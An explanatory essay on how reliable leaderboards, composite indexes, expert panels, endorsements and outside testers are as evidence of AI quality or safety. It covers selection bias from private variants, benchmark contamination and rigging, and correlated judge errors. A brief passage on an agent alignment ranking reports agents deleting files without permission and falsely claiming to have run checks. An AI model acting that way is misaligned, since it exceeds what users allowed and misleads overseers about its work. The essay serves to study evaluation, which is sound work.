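# How far leaderboards, expert reviews and endorsements can be trusted as evidence that an AI system is good or safe

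## What a ranking, a review and an endorsement each claim

AI evaluation means judging how well an AI system works and how safely it behaves. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few of the people who must choose among these models can test them properly, so buyers, journalists, developers and governments rely on evidence from others, such as test scores, public rankings, expert opinions and reports from outside testers. Most of this evidence makes a fairly narrow claim, but readers tend to draw a broader conclusion.

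Three rankings published in November 2026 each put a different model first. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a bulletin from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard (2026), which ranks models by public vote, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. All three rankings may be correct, because each measures something different.

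### Benchmark tables

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Academic groups, testing firms and AI developers write benchmarks, and developers usually publish a table of results when they launch a model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics test GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

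A GSM8K score is the share of the benchmark's grade-school math word problems that a model got right. Readers infer from a high score that the model reasons well about mathematics, which follows only if these problems are a fair sample of mathematical reasoning. Testing specialists call the quality a score is meant to measure, here mathematical reasoning, the construct.

A claim about a model can go well beyond what the scores presented with it measure. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world, where "aligned" means roughly that a model does what its makers and users intend. The headline scores beside that sentence are 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. These scores measure ability, so the claim about alignment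 needs other evidence.

### Voting leaderboards

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Nobody marks either answer right or wrong. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of another Google model, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen, although Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, was added in September.

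Arena heads the page with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", but many readers want an answer to a broader question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the site as the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models, with great influence on the press, the industry and academic research.

Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength score per competitor. A simple share of wins would ignore the strength of the opponents, as Singh and colleagues explain, so an AI model compared mostly with weak opponents would look strong. Bradley-Terry assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths, so if A is twice as strong as B, A wins two comparisons out of three. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most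 probable.

Arena reports these strengths on a logarithmic scale, multiplied by 400 and raised by 1,000, so that they look like the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model leads another by *d* points, its chance of winning a comparison between them is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the leading model wins about 64% of comparisons. For a lead of 17 points, the same steps give 1 divided by 1.907, or about 52%. The table applies the formula to several gaps, including some from the November ranking.

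| Lead in points | Example from 22 November 2026 | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 50% |
| 7 | First place over second | 51% |
| 17 | | 52% |
| 25 | Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Fable 5.2 | 54% |
| 100 | | 64% |
| 222 | Gemini 4 Carbon over Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model | 78% |
| 400 | | 91% |

Voters would prefer the first-place model to the eighth-place model about 54 times in 100. They would prefer the small IBM model to the first-place model about one time in five.

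Only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1,527 means nothing on its own. Giving each model a single score also forces the models into one order. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, whatever voters ask. A single score is a poor description of a model that beats one rival on code and loses to another on poetry.

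### Composite indexes

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, that model scores 65, the highest of 74 models. Gemini 4 Carbon, the voters' favourite, scored 60 in mid-November.

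The firm says that the index may not suit every use but that it compares language models more usefully than any other existing metric. The index is a weighted average, and people chose the weights, though readers who see the word "intelligence" will probably take the number for something like an IQ. A test of changes to real software projects counts for 15% and a test of office automation for 5%, and a buyer who automates offices might well want those weights reversed.

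AI models also do part of the marking, so the index contains a fair amount of opinion. One component, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long simulated business projects and counts for 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis grades this work with panels of three judge models from different makers, partly to limit any bias towards models from a judge's own family.

An index score also depends on the date. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave the same model 53. The firm had changed the tests in between, and other leading models' scores also fell, with Claude Opus 5 dropping from 63 to 51. The researcher Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, stores the date of each set because a difference between two versions of the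 index may come from the tests as much as from the models.

A buyer who read only the tied totals in that September bulletin would also have missed some large differences. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both had 53 points, but Astra scored 59% on a test of work in a computer terminal and Fable scored 52%. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on a set of tasks from 44 occupations, where it took far fewer steps per task than its rivals.

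### Expert panels and endorsements

An expert panel is a group of specialists who examine something and grade or describe it. Researchers, companies and governments convene panels. Readers usually infer that the members know the subject and formed their views separately, and that another panel would have reached much the same result.

Bean and colleagues measured how much expert reviewers agree. They recruited 29 specialists in machine learning and language processing, matched them to papers by expertise, and had them answer the same list of questions about 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate, even though the reviewers had the same instructions and read the same text. The questions were mostly about what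 a paper contained, and answering those is easier than predicting whether a model will be safe.

Sometimes experts write the marking criteria but don't mark the answers. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 health conversations, but when Artificial Analysis runs it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applies them. In that case, a good score means that an AI model, not a doctor, judged that the answers met the physicians' criteria.

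An endorsement is a favourable statement about a system by an expert or organisation other than its developer. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes one from Silas Alberti of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Alberti praises the model's writing and its grasp of code, and reports state-of-the-art results on Cognition's "internal testing benchmark". His endorsement amounts to a claim that Cognition ran its own test and liked the model enough to build it into a product. That is evidence in the model's favour, since Cognition would lose customers if the model were bad. But Cognition is also a business partner, OpenAI chose which quotations to print, and a firm that tried the model and gave up on it would be unlikely to appear on the page.

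Signals that look separate can also share a source. Cognition wrote the software test that makes up 15% of the current Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so this doesn't suggest wrongdoing, but anyone who treats Cognition's endorsement and the index as independent opinions counts some of Cognition's judgement twice.

### Outside testers' reports

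A third-party evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests a model and reports on it. Some measure ability, and others look for dangerous behaviour. Their reports give results under stated conditions, and readers infer that the evaluator examined the product they will use and was free to publish unfavourable results.

Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 before release, with Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic's safeguards send requests they flag as risky to an older Claude model, and older models produced about 4% of the output in these tests, so the score of 66 is for a combination of models. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that evaluators of the earlier Claude Fable 5 had to choose between testing the new model alone and testing what customers would actually get, including refusals and answers from substituted models. Either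 choice is defensible, but the two can produce different scores for what the public knows as one model.

In October, Arena (2026) introduced the Alignment Index, a ranking that comes closer to measuring safety. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave AI agents real work, and it counts failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. A high rank shows that a model did fewer of these things for these users. It doesn't show whether the model would also behave well with more power, or with a user who wanted to do harm.

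### Where ground truth is missing

People who judge AI systems often lack a ground truth, an agreed correct answer against which anyone can check a score or an opinion. Weather forecasters have one, because they can compare a forecast with the next day's weather.

Some questions have a correct answer that is expensive to check. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions with an answer key. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* reports that experts with doctorates score 65% on it, and skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. When a model answers a new question of this kind, a customer cannot check the answer by looking it up, and a single hired specialist might well be wrong too. Paying for more specialists would help in these cases.

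Benchmark scores are less helpful where people disagree about what counts as good. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what they set out to measure, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Their example is "harmlessness". If a model refuses to explain how a poison works, one reader may think it careful while a toxicology student finds it useless. Anyone scoring harmlessness has to choose one of these views or average them, and further testing won't show which is correct.

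Serious harm is hardest to assess when it is very rare or has yet to occur. Suppose an agent did something disastrous once in a million sessions. A study of 90,000 sessions would have about a 91% chance of containing no disaster, yet the agent would cause about one a day if it ran a million sessions daily. Arena's Alignment Index counts small, common failures instead. That is a reasonable substitute if the models that delete files without permission are also the ones most likely to do something far worse. This assumption is plausible but very hard to test before the more serious harm occurs.

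### Reliability, validity and Goodhart's law

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Voting leaderboards can be reliable because random differences between voters cancel out as votes accumulate. But a rank is less certain than it looks. Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each position, which gives the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error around all the scores. If every score in the November table had a margin of five points either way, for example, Gemini 4 Carbon and the model behind it would be tied, and Claude Fable 5.2, nominally eighth, could be anywhere from third to fifteenth or lower. Epoch AI, a research group with its own composite index, also publishes a range with each score.

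Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, Arena's ranking of AI agents included a "steerability" score, which was meant to measure how well an agent responds to its user. Until 30 September 2026, the score covered only what happened after a user had corrected a mistake. An agent that made twenty mistakes and fixed eighteen would have beaten an agent that made one and failed to fix it, and an agent that got everything right earned no credit. Arena could have repeated the measurement on a million more sessions and obtained the same order each time. It changed the definition because that order didn't show how well agents respond to their users.

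Extra data does not correct this kind of error. Arena tells voters in its *FAQ* that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". More votes do make it more reliable, but whether they make it more representative depends on who casts them and what those voters ask. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one new type of comparison favoured whichever answer appeared on the left, and it adjusted the statistics to remove the effect. Without that adjustment, more votes would have produced a more precise figure with the same bias.

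But reliability does limit what a ranking can show. If the order of the models changed every time the test was repeated, the ranking could not support any conclusion about that order, however well chosen the tasks were.

A test can also become less valid after it becomes popular. Singh and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A developer can raise a score by building a better model or by fitting the model to the test, and fitting it to the test is often easier. This can happen through contamination, when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Partly for such reasons, test makers now keep more of their questions secret. Since October 2026, 60% of the Intelligence Index has rested on private tasks or withheld answers. Secrecy makes it harder to train for the test, but it also keeps outsiders from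 checking whether the questions are good.

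## Theory: how choosing the best of many scores inflates a ranking

A developer can raise a published score, without improving a model or seeing the test questions, by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Every score contains some luck, and the best of several probably contains more good luck than most, so it overstates the model's strength. Statisticians call this error selection bias. It matters on Arena because developers can enter private variants, which are versions of a model that visitors vote on before release and whose scores stay unpublished. Singh and colleagues counted 27 from Meta before a single release.

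### Why the best of several scores is too high

A model's score is its true strength plus an error. On Arena, the true strength is the score the model would get from unlimited votes, and the error depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. For a single model, the error is zero on average, and its typical size is called the standard error.

Suppose a developer enters two identical versions of a model whose true strength is 1,500 points, and publishes the higher score. That score is below 1,500 only if both versions were unlucky, which happens one time in four. With 27 identical versions, the chance that all are unlucky is about one in 134 million, so the published score will almost certainly be too high.

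Singh and colleagues prove the general case. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. The probability that *k* independent scores are all at most x is F(x)^k. A fraction gets smaller when multiplied by itself, so the best of *k* scores is more likely than a single score to exceed any given level. The best score is therefore higher on average than a single score whenever *k* is at least two and the scores vary.

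The bias depends on the number of versions and the standard error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of two scores is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, the highest of ten 1.54, and the highest of 27 almost exactly 2. A standard error of 10 points takes about 1,200 votes between evenly matched models. At that level, a developer with 27 identical versions can expect to gain about 20 points. In Arena's November table, 25 points separated first place from eighth.

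The gain is smaller if the versions share their luck. Suppose that the errors of any two versions have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each error then has a shared part and a part of its own:

error = √r × shared luck + √(1−r) × own luck

Shared luck raises or lowers every version's score by the same amount, so it doesn't add to the expected gain from picking the best one. If the versions' errors have correlation r, that gain is multiplied by √(1−r), because only the luck that differs between versions contributes to it. The table shows the expected gain in points for a standard error of 10.

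| Versions tested | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 15.9 | 7.1 |

The first few extra versions raise the best score most, and going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5 points even when the errors are unrelated. On Arena the errors should be largely unrelated, because different visitors judge each variant. On a fixed benchmark every version answers the same questions, so much of their error is shared.

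### The dispute over 100 points or 11

Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger gain. They simulated a developer that draws up to 50 variants from a bell curve centred on 1,200 points and keeps the highest. Their May 2025 version reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in the main text, but about 50 points from 20 variants in an appendix. These figures are inconsistent, because testing more variants should increase the gain. The first requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. The abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS in 2025, gives no figure for the gain.

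Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its leaderboard, because the result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes another simulation, which used the Bradley-Terry model and started from real Arena data. The variants were identical, so any gain came from luck. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

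The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone are fairly close. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues also consider 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and calculate a standard error of 6.3 points and a bias of 17.7. Their formula is an approximation that overestimates the bias for so few variants. The exact multiplier for 50 variants gives about 14 points, which isn't far from Arena's 11.

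Most of the disagreement is about real differences between variants. Developers usually test models with different training data or settings, and some of these are better than others. Suppose that the true strengths of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest score will then be about 47 points above the average variant's true strength. Luck accounts for only about 9% of the variance in these scores, so it contributes about 4 of the 47 points. The other 43 reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, which would remain after a million more votes.

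Arena is therefore right that the simulation mixed luck with real improvement, and that helping a developer find its best model is a proper use of a leaderboard. If the company releases the variant it tested, customers get those 43 points too. Arena is also right that the 100-point and 50-point figures don't measure what happened on its site, because the spread was assumed. The private variants' scores would better show how much they differed, but Arena's policy is to publish results only for publicly available models.

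But Singh and colleagues are right that extra attempts give a developer an advantage that more votes won't remove. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could choose among several private variants while the rival submitted only one. It would be wrong to take this ranking as evidence that the first developer generally builds better models. Repeated selection also favours whatever Arena's voters like, which may have little to do with accuracy or safety.

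The bias fades, as Arena says, but only gradually if the score combines votes cast before and after the choice. The later votes are free of selection bias, but they only dilute the earlier ones. If 27 identical variants had 2,000 votes each, the best score would be about 15 points too high. Another 2,000 votes on the chosen variant would halve that bias, and 18,000 would reduce it to under 2 points. Using only the new votes would remove it immediately.

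In its reply, Arena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A developer that tested ten identical variants with 2,000 votes each would therefore get no label, even though choosing the best score would inflate it by about 12 points. The error is also largest at launch, when a new model's rank is most likely to make the news.

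### How much hidden selection a lead can survive

Outsiders usually can't subtract the bias from a published score, because developers rarely say how many variants they tested or how similar these were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead ask how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead over a particular rival stopped being good evidence. They base this approach on the "file-drawer" number in statistics, which is the number of unpublished failures it would take to undermine a published finding.

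They begin by dividing the lead by its standard error, which gives a number called *z*. If the developer tested only one model, a *z* above 1.645 is enough, because luck alone would produce such a lead less than 5% of the time. If the developer chose the best of *k* variants, the lead must be larger. Yang and Chen calculate how much larger in the case where luck is most misleading, when every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best variant leads by at least *z* is then

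p = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √c × H) / √(1−c))^k]

Here H is the luck that all the variants' leads share, *c* is the correlation between those leads, and Φ gives the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below a given number. Once H is fixed, the leads are independent, so Φ raised to the power *k* is the chance that none of them reaches *z*, and 1 minus this is the chance that at least one does. The leads are correlated even when the variants' own scores are unrelated, because we calculate each lead by subtracting the same rival's score.

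Yang and Chen then find the largest *k* that keeps this chance at or below 5%, and repeat the calculation for different assumptions about how similar the variants were to produce a "sensitivity curve". The table gives points on the curve for the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models by the company Hugging Face. The model's lead had a *z* of 2.61, and the figures allow for uncertainty in the other quantities the researchers had to estimate.

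| Lowest correlation between any two variants' scores | Most hidden variants the lead can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 or more |

If the developer had tested 27 variants, the lead would be good evidence only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.849. In the most uniform family of public models that Yang and Chen measured on this leaderboard's score, the lowest correlation between any pair was 0.792. Someone defending the ranking would therefore have to assume that the developer's private variants were more alike than the models in that family. They could have been, so we can't tell from the curve whether the lead was real.

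The assumption is about the lowest correlation because an average can hide an unusual variant. Twenty-six near copies and one very different model would have a high average correlation, but the different model would still give the developer a second real chance of a lucky score.

### The correlation has to match the score

Yang and Chen show that comparing two models' answers across all the questions can be a badly misleading way to measure how alike the models are. They trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,319 from the mathematics test GSM8K. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 across all the questions together, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which is the kind of number the leaderboard ranks by.

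The gap arises because the leaderboard weights each benchmark equally, regardless of size. Scores from small benchmarks are less precise, so GSM8K supplied about 9% of the questions but 91% of the random variation in the combined score. The variants' errors had a correlation of only 0.40 on GSM8K, compared with 0.94 on MMLU. Pooling the questions therefore mostly measures how alike the variants are on MMLU, while the random variation that could change their ranking comes mostly from GSM8K.

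The correlation makes a large difference to the bias. With 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, the expected gain is about 6 points if the correlation is 0.90 and about 15 if it is 0.46. A reader who assumed 0.90 when the true value was 0.46 would miss more than half of the inflation.

Even the correlation of 0.46 depends on what counts as luck. It comes from treating each MMLU question as a separate random draw, but MMLU covers 57 subjects, and its makers might have picked different subjects as well as different questions. When Yang and Chen redrew whole subjects, the correlation for the same five models rose to 0.92, because MMLU then contributed much more of the random variation and the models were very alike on MMLU. Neither figure is uniquely correct, so anyone who corrects for hidden selection has to say which kind of luck the correction covers.

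### Most neighbouring ranks were too close to call

Yang and Chen also checked 394 cases on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard where one developer's model ranked just above another's. They found that in 391 of them, the claim that the higher-ranked model was better lacked statistical support, even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what the ordinary test requires.

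Only the top three models' claims passed the ordinary test. After a correction for 27 hidden variants with a minimum correlation of 0.56, the first and third claims were no longer supported. Correcting for only three variants would have been enough to rule out support for the third. The method could not assess the second model's claim because the model was too similar to its rival, though a cruder and usually stricter correction upheld its lead. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model had a *z* of 3.01, and its lead was still supported after every correction.

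Ordinary sampling error was enough to explain almost every one-place difference in this ranking, so hidden selection was a secondary problem for most of it. A small lead can still be real, and the test may have had too few questions to confirm it. These results don't cast doubt on large gaps, such as the one between first place and hundredth.

Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard's operator ask developers how many variants they tested and request a record of how they chose that set before seeing any scores. The operator could then publish a sensitivity curve and its assumptions. If new questions are available, retesting the winner on them would be simpler, and its earlier luck wouldn't carry over.

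### The Ladder mechanism

The record of when the developer fixed its variants matters because the calculation doesn't cover a developer that uses each score to design the next variant. Such a developer could make hundreds of small random changes to a model and keep every change that raised the model's score on a hidden test. Many of those changes would have raised the score only by luck, so the score would climb while the model stayed much the same.

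In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed an early remedy for machine-learning competitions, the Ladder mechanism. It shows an entrant a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a meaningful margin. Otherwise the old score stays. Small random changes rarely clear the margin, so an entrant learns very little by trying them. Small real improvements also go unrecorded.

The Ladder limits what developers can learn from repeated scores. It would do little against a developer that could see the full score of each private variant and choose among them, and it can't stop anyone from training on leaked test questions.

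### How hard it is to rig a ranking by training for it

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) study developers that do train on the test. They treat a ranking based on many tasks as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Training a model on a task's questions resembles bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot without reordering the others. Researchers who study voting call this "shift bribery" and already know a good deal about how hard it is.

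The difficulty depends on how the leaderboard combines the tasks. Most leaderboards average the scores, which makes the developer's problem easy. Suppose the leader averages 75% on ten tasks and a challenger averages 70%. The challenger needs 50 more percentage points in total to catch up. If it scores 45% on its worst task, training on that task's answers could add 55 points and put it first. In general, a developer can train on the tasks in order of how much it could gain on each, starting with the largest, until it has closed the gap.

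Some leaderboards instead rank models by mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. The size of a win doesn't count, so one large gain can't make up for narrow defeats on many other tasks. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under this rule, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of tasks and models grows.

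The NP-hardness result offers limited reassurance because it describes the hardest possible cases, and a real leaderboard may be an easy one. With 24 tasks there are only about 17 million possible sets, few enough for a computer to check them all. Gordienko and colleagues used standard optimisation software to find exact answers for thousands of models. A developer also doesn't need the cheapest set, because any set that puts its model first will do. With enough money, it could train on every task.

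A more useful measure is the number of tasks a developer would have to train on. Gordienko and colleagues calculated this for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and for 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Besides averages and win rates, they ranked models by median score and by whether they match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks the typical model would need to train on to come first.

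| Way of combining tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The calculation assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. Real training on leaked questions may help less, so a developer would probably need to train on more tasks than the table shows.

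But the typical model in the table is far from the top, and strong models need to train on far fewer tasks to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models (roughly 44) could have reached first place by training on five tasks or fewer under averaging, and about 0.5% (roughly 22) under the mean win rate. The mean win rate makes cheating much harder for a typical model, but it gives less protection against cheating by the few models already near the top.

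The mean win rate has its own drawback, since adding or removing one model can change the order of the others. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University, originally used it. Partly for this reason, HELM Capabilities instead used average scores in 2025, which are easier to rig. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is also a weighted average. A ten-point gain on one of the tests that count for 15% would raise a model's total by 1.5 points, enough to have broken September's tie for first place.

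## Theory: why many endorsements can carry the weight of one

A lucky score matters less if other judges reached the same verdict on their own. Ten favourable reviews are much stronger evidence than one if each reviewer examined the system separately and any mistakes they made were unrelated. They add far less if the reviewers copied one another, share the same blind spots, or appear only because the developer picked them.

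### Information cascades

Herding occurs when judges follow earlier judgements instead of adding information of their own. Perfectly rational people can do this. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which 100 people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally trustworthy, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person realises that the first must have had a tip for A. That tip cancels their own tip for B, so they fall back on the 51% and choose A too. The second person would have chosen A whatever their tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All 100 people end up at A, although the tips together make it practically certain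 that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person does best to follow earlier choices regardless of their own information.

Their model fits reviewers who judge in turn whether an AI system is safe. Suppose that safe and unsafe are equally likely at the start, and that each reviewer's private evidence is right two times in three. Reviewers see earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and they toss a coin if the two sides balance. The first reviewer follows their own evidence. The second gives the same verdict if their evidence agrees, and otherwise tosses the coin. The chance of two "safe" verdicts is therefore

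if the system is safe: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

if it is unsafe: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

Two "safe" verdicts thus favour safety by odds of 5 to 2. Suppose a third reviewer's own evidence favours danger by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 4 in favour of safety, a 56% chance that the system is safe, so the third reviewer rationally ignores their own evidence and says "safe". Because the third reviewer would have said "safe" whatever their own evidence, the fourth learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth therefore also ignores their own evidence and says "safe", as does everyone after.

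If the first two reviewers disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. Each pair starts a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9, so the eventual cascade is correct 5 times in 7. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten reviewers is about one in 1,800.

| How the reviewers decide | Chance of the right verdict |
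|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 67% |
| A long line of reviewers who see earlier verdicts | 71% |
| Majority of 3 independent reviewers | 74% |
| Majority of 11 independent reviewers | 88% |

A thousand reviewers who judge one after another in a line are less reliable than three who work separately. A buyer who treated eleven "safe" verdicts as independent would put the odds of safety at 2,048 to 1. If the verdicts came from a cascade, the odds would be only 5 to 2, barely better than the 2 to 1 from a single endorsement.

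Both papers suggest ways to limit the damage. Banerjee notes that people who didn't yet know their place in line might all agree that the first few should choose without seeing anyone else's choice. For AI reviews, that would mean having the first few reviewers reach their verdicts without seeing each other's. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see earlier actions with people who see the information behind them. When people see the information, each new piece of evidence adds to what everyone knows, and enough contrary evidence eventually changes the verdict. Reviewers who publish their test results therefore help later reviewers more than those who publish only a recommendation.

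Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. Suppose someone publishes an unfavourable result from a test that is right three times in four. The odds that the system is safe fall from 5:2 to 5:6, and the next reviewer has reason to use their own evidence again, however many endorsements came before.

The result depends partly on verdicts being all or nothing. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) discuss the criticism that herds disappear if investors choose how much to invest instead of whether to. A graded choice reveals more of a person's private evidence, so a detailed score would give later reviewers more information than a bare endorsement. They answer that herds can return once investors choose when to act, so graded verdicts offer only partial protection. Real reviewers may also copy each other more or less than the rational reviewers in the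 model, so researchers have run trials on social influence.

### Errors shared without copying

Judges who never see one another's verdicts can still make the same mistakes. Averaging their scores cancels much of their separate error but none of the error they share. Shared error therefore makes a panel less reliable, whereas shared luck among several versions of a system limits what a developer gains by picking the best one.

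Suppose that *n* judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is σ² × (1 + (n−1)r) / n. For independent judges it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in 1965 for samples of people who resemble one another. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges. As a panel grows, its worth approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 is never worth more than two independent judges, however large it is.

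| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Errors in AI evaluation can become correlated in many ways. Experts who rely on the same benchmark share the errors caused by its faulty questions. If a developer gives all outside testers the same week of access, they will all tend to miss failures that take a month to appear. People with the same training look for the same problems, and organisations with the same funder may avoid the same awkward questions. AI judges may have learned from much the same text. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites research that also attributes correlated errors to similar alignment training and to distillation, in which one model learns from another's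 output.

### How alike AI judges' mistakes are

Researchers can measure how often AI judges make the same mistakes by testing them on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common might exceed 33%, but a mistake that every judge is prone to make is still a problem for a panel.

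The most direct test of a panel is *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have made unanimous errors about 0.02% of the time.

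The answer key for this result was the majority opinion of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a unanimous panel that disagreed with the key wasn't necessarily wrong. But Kohli found nearly the same value, 1.99 judges, on a different test with firm answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Samples of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and is based on the same people whose opinions formed the key.

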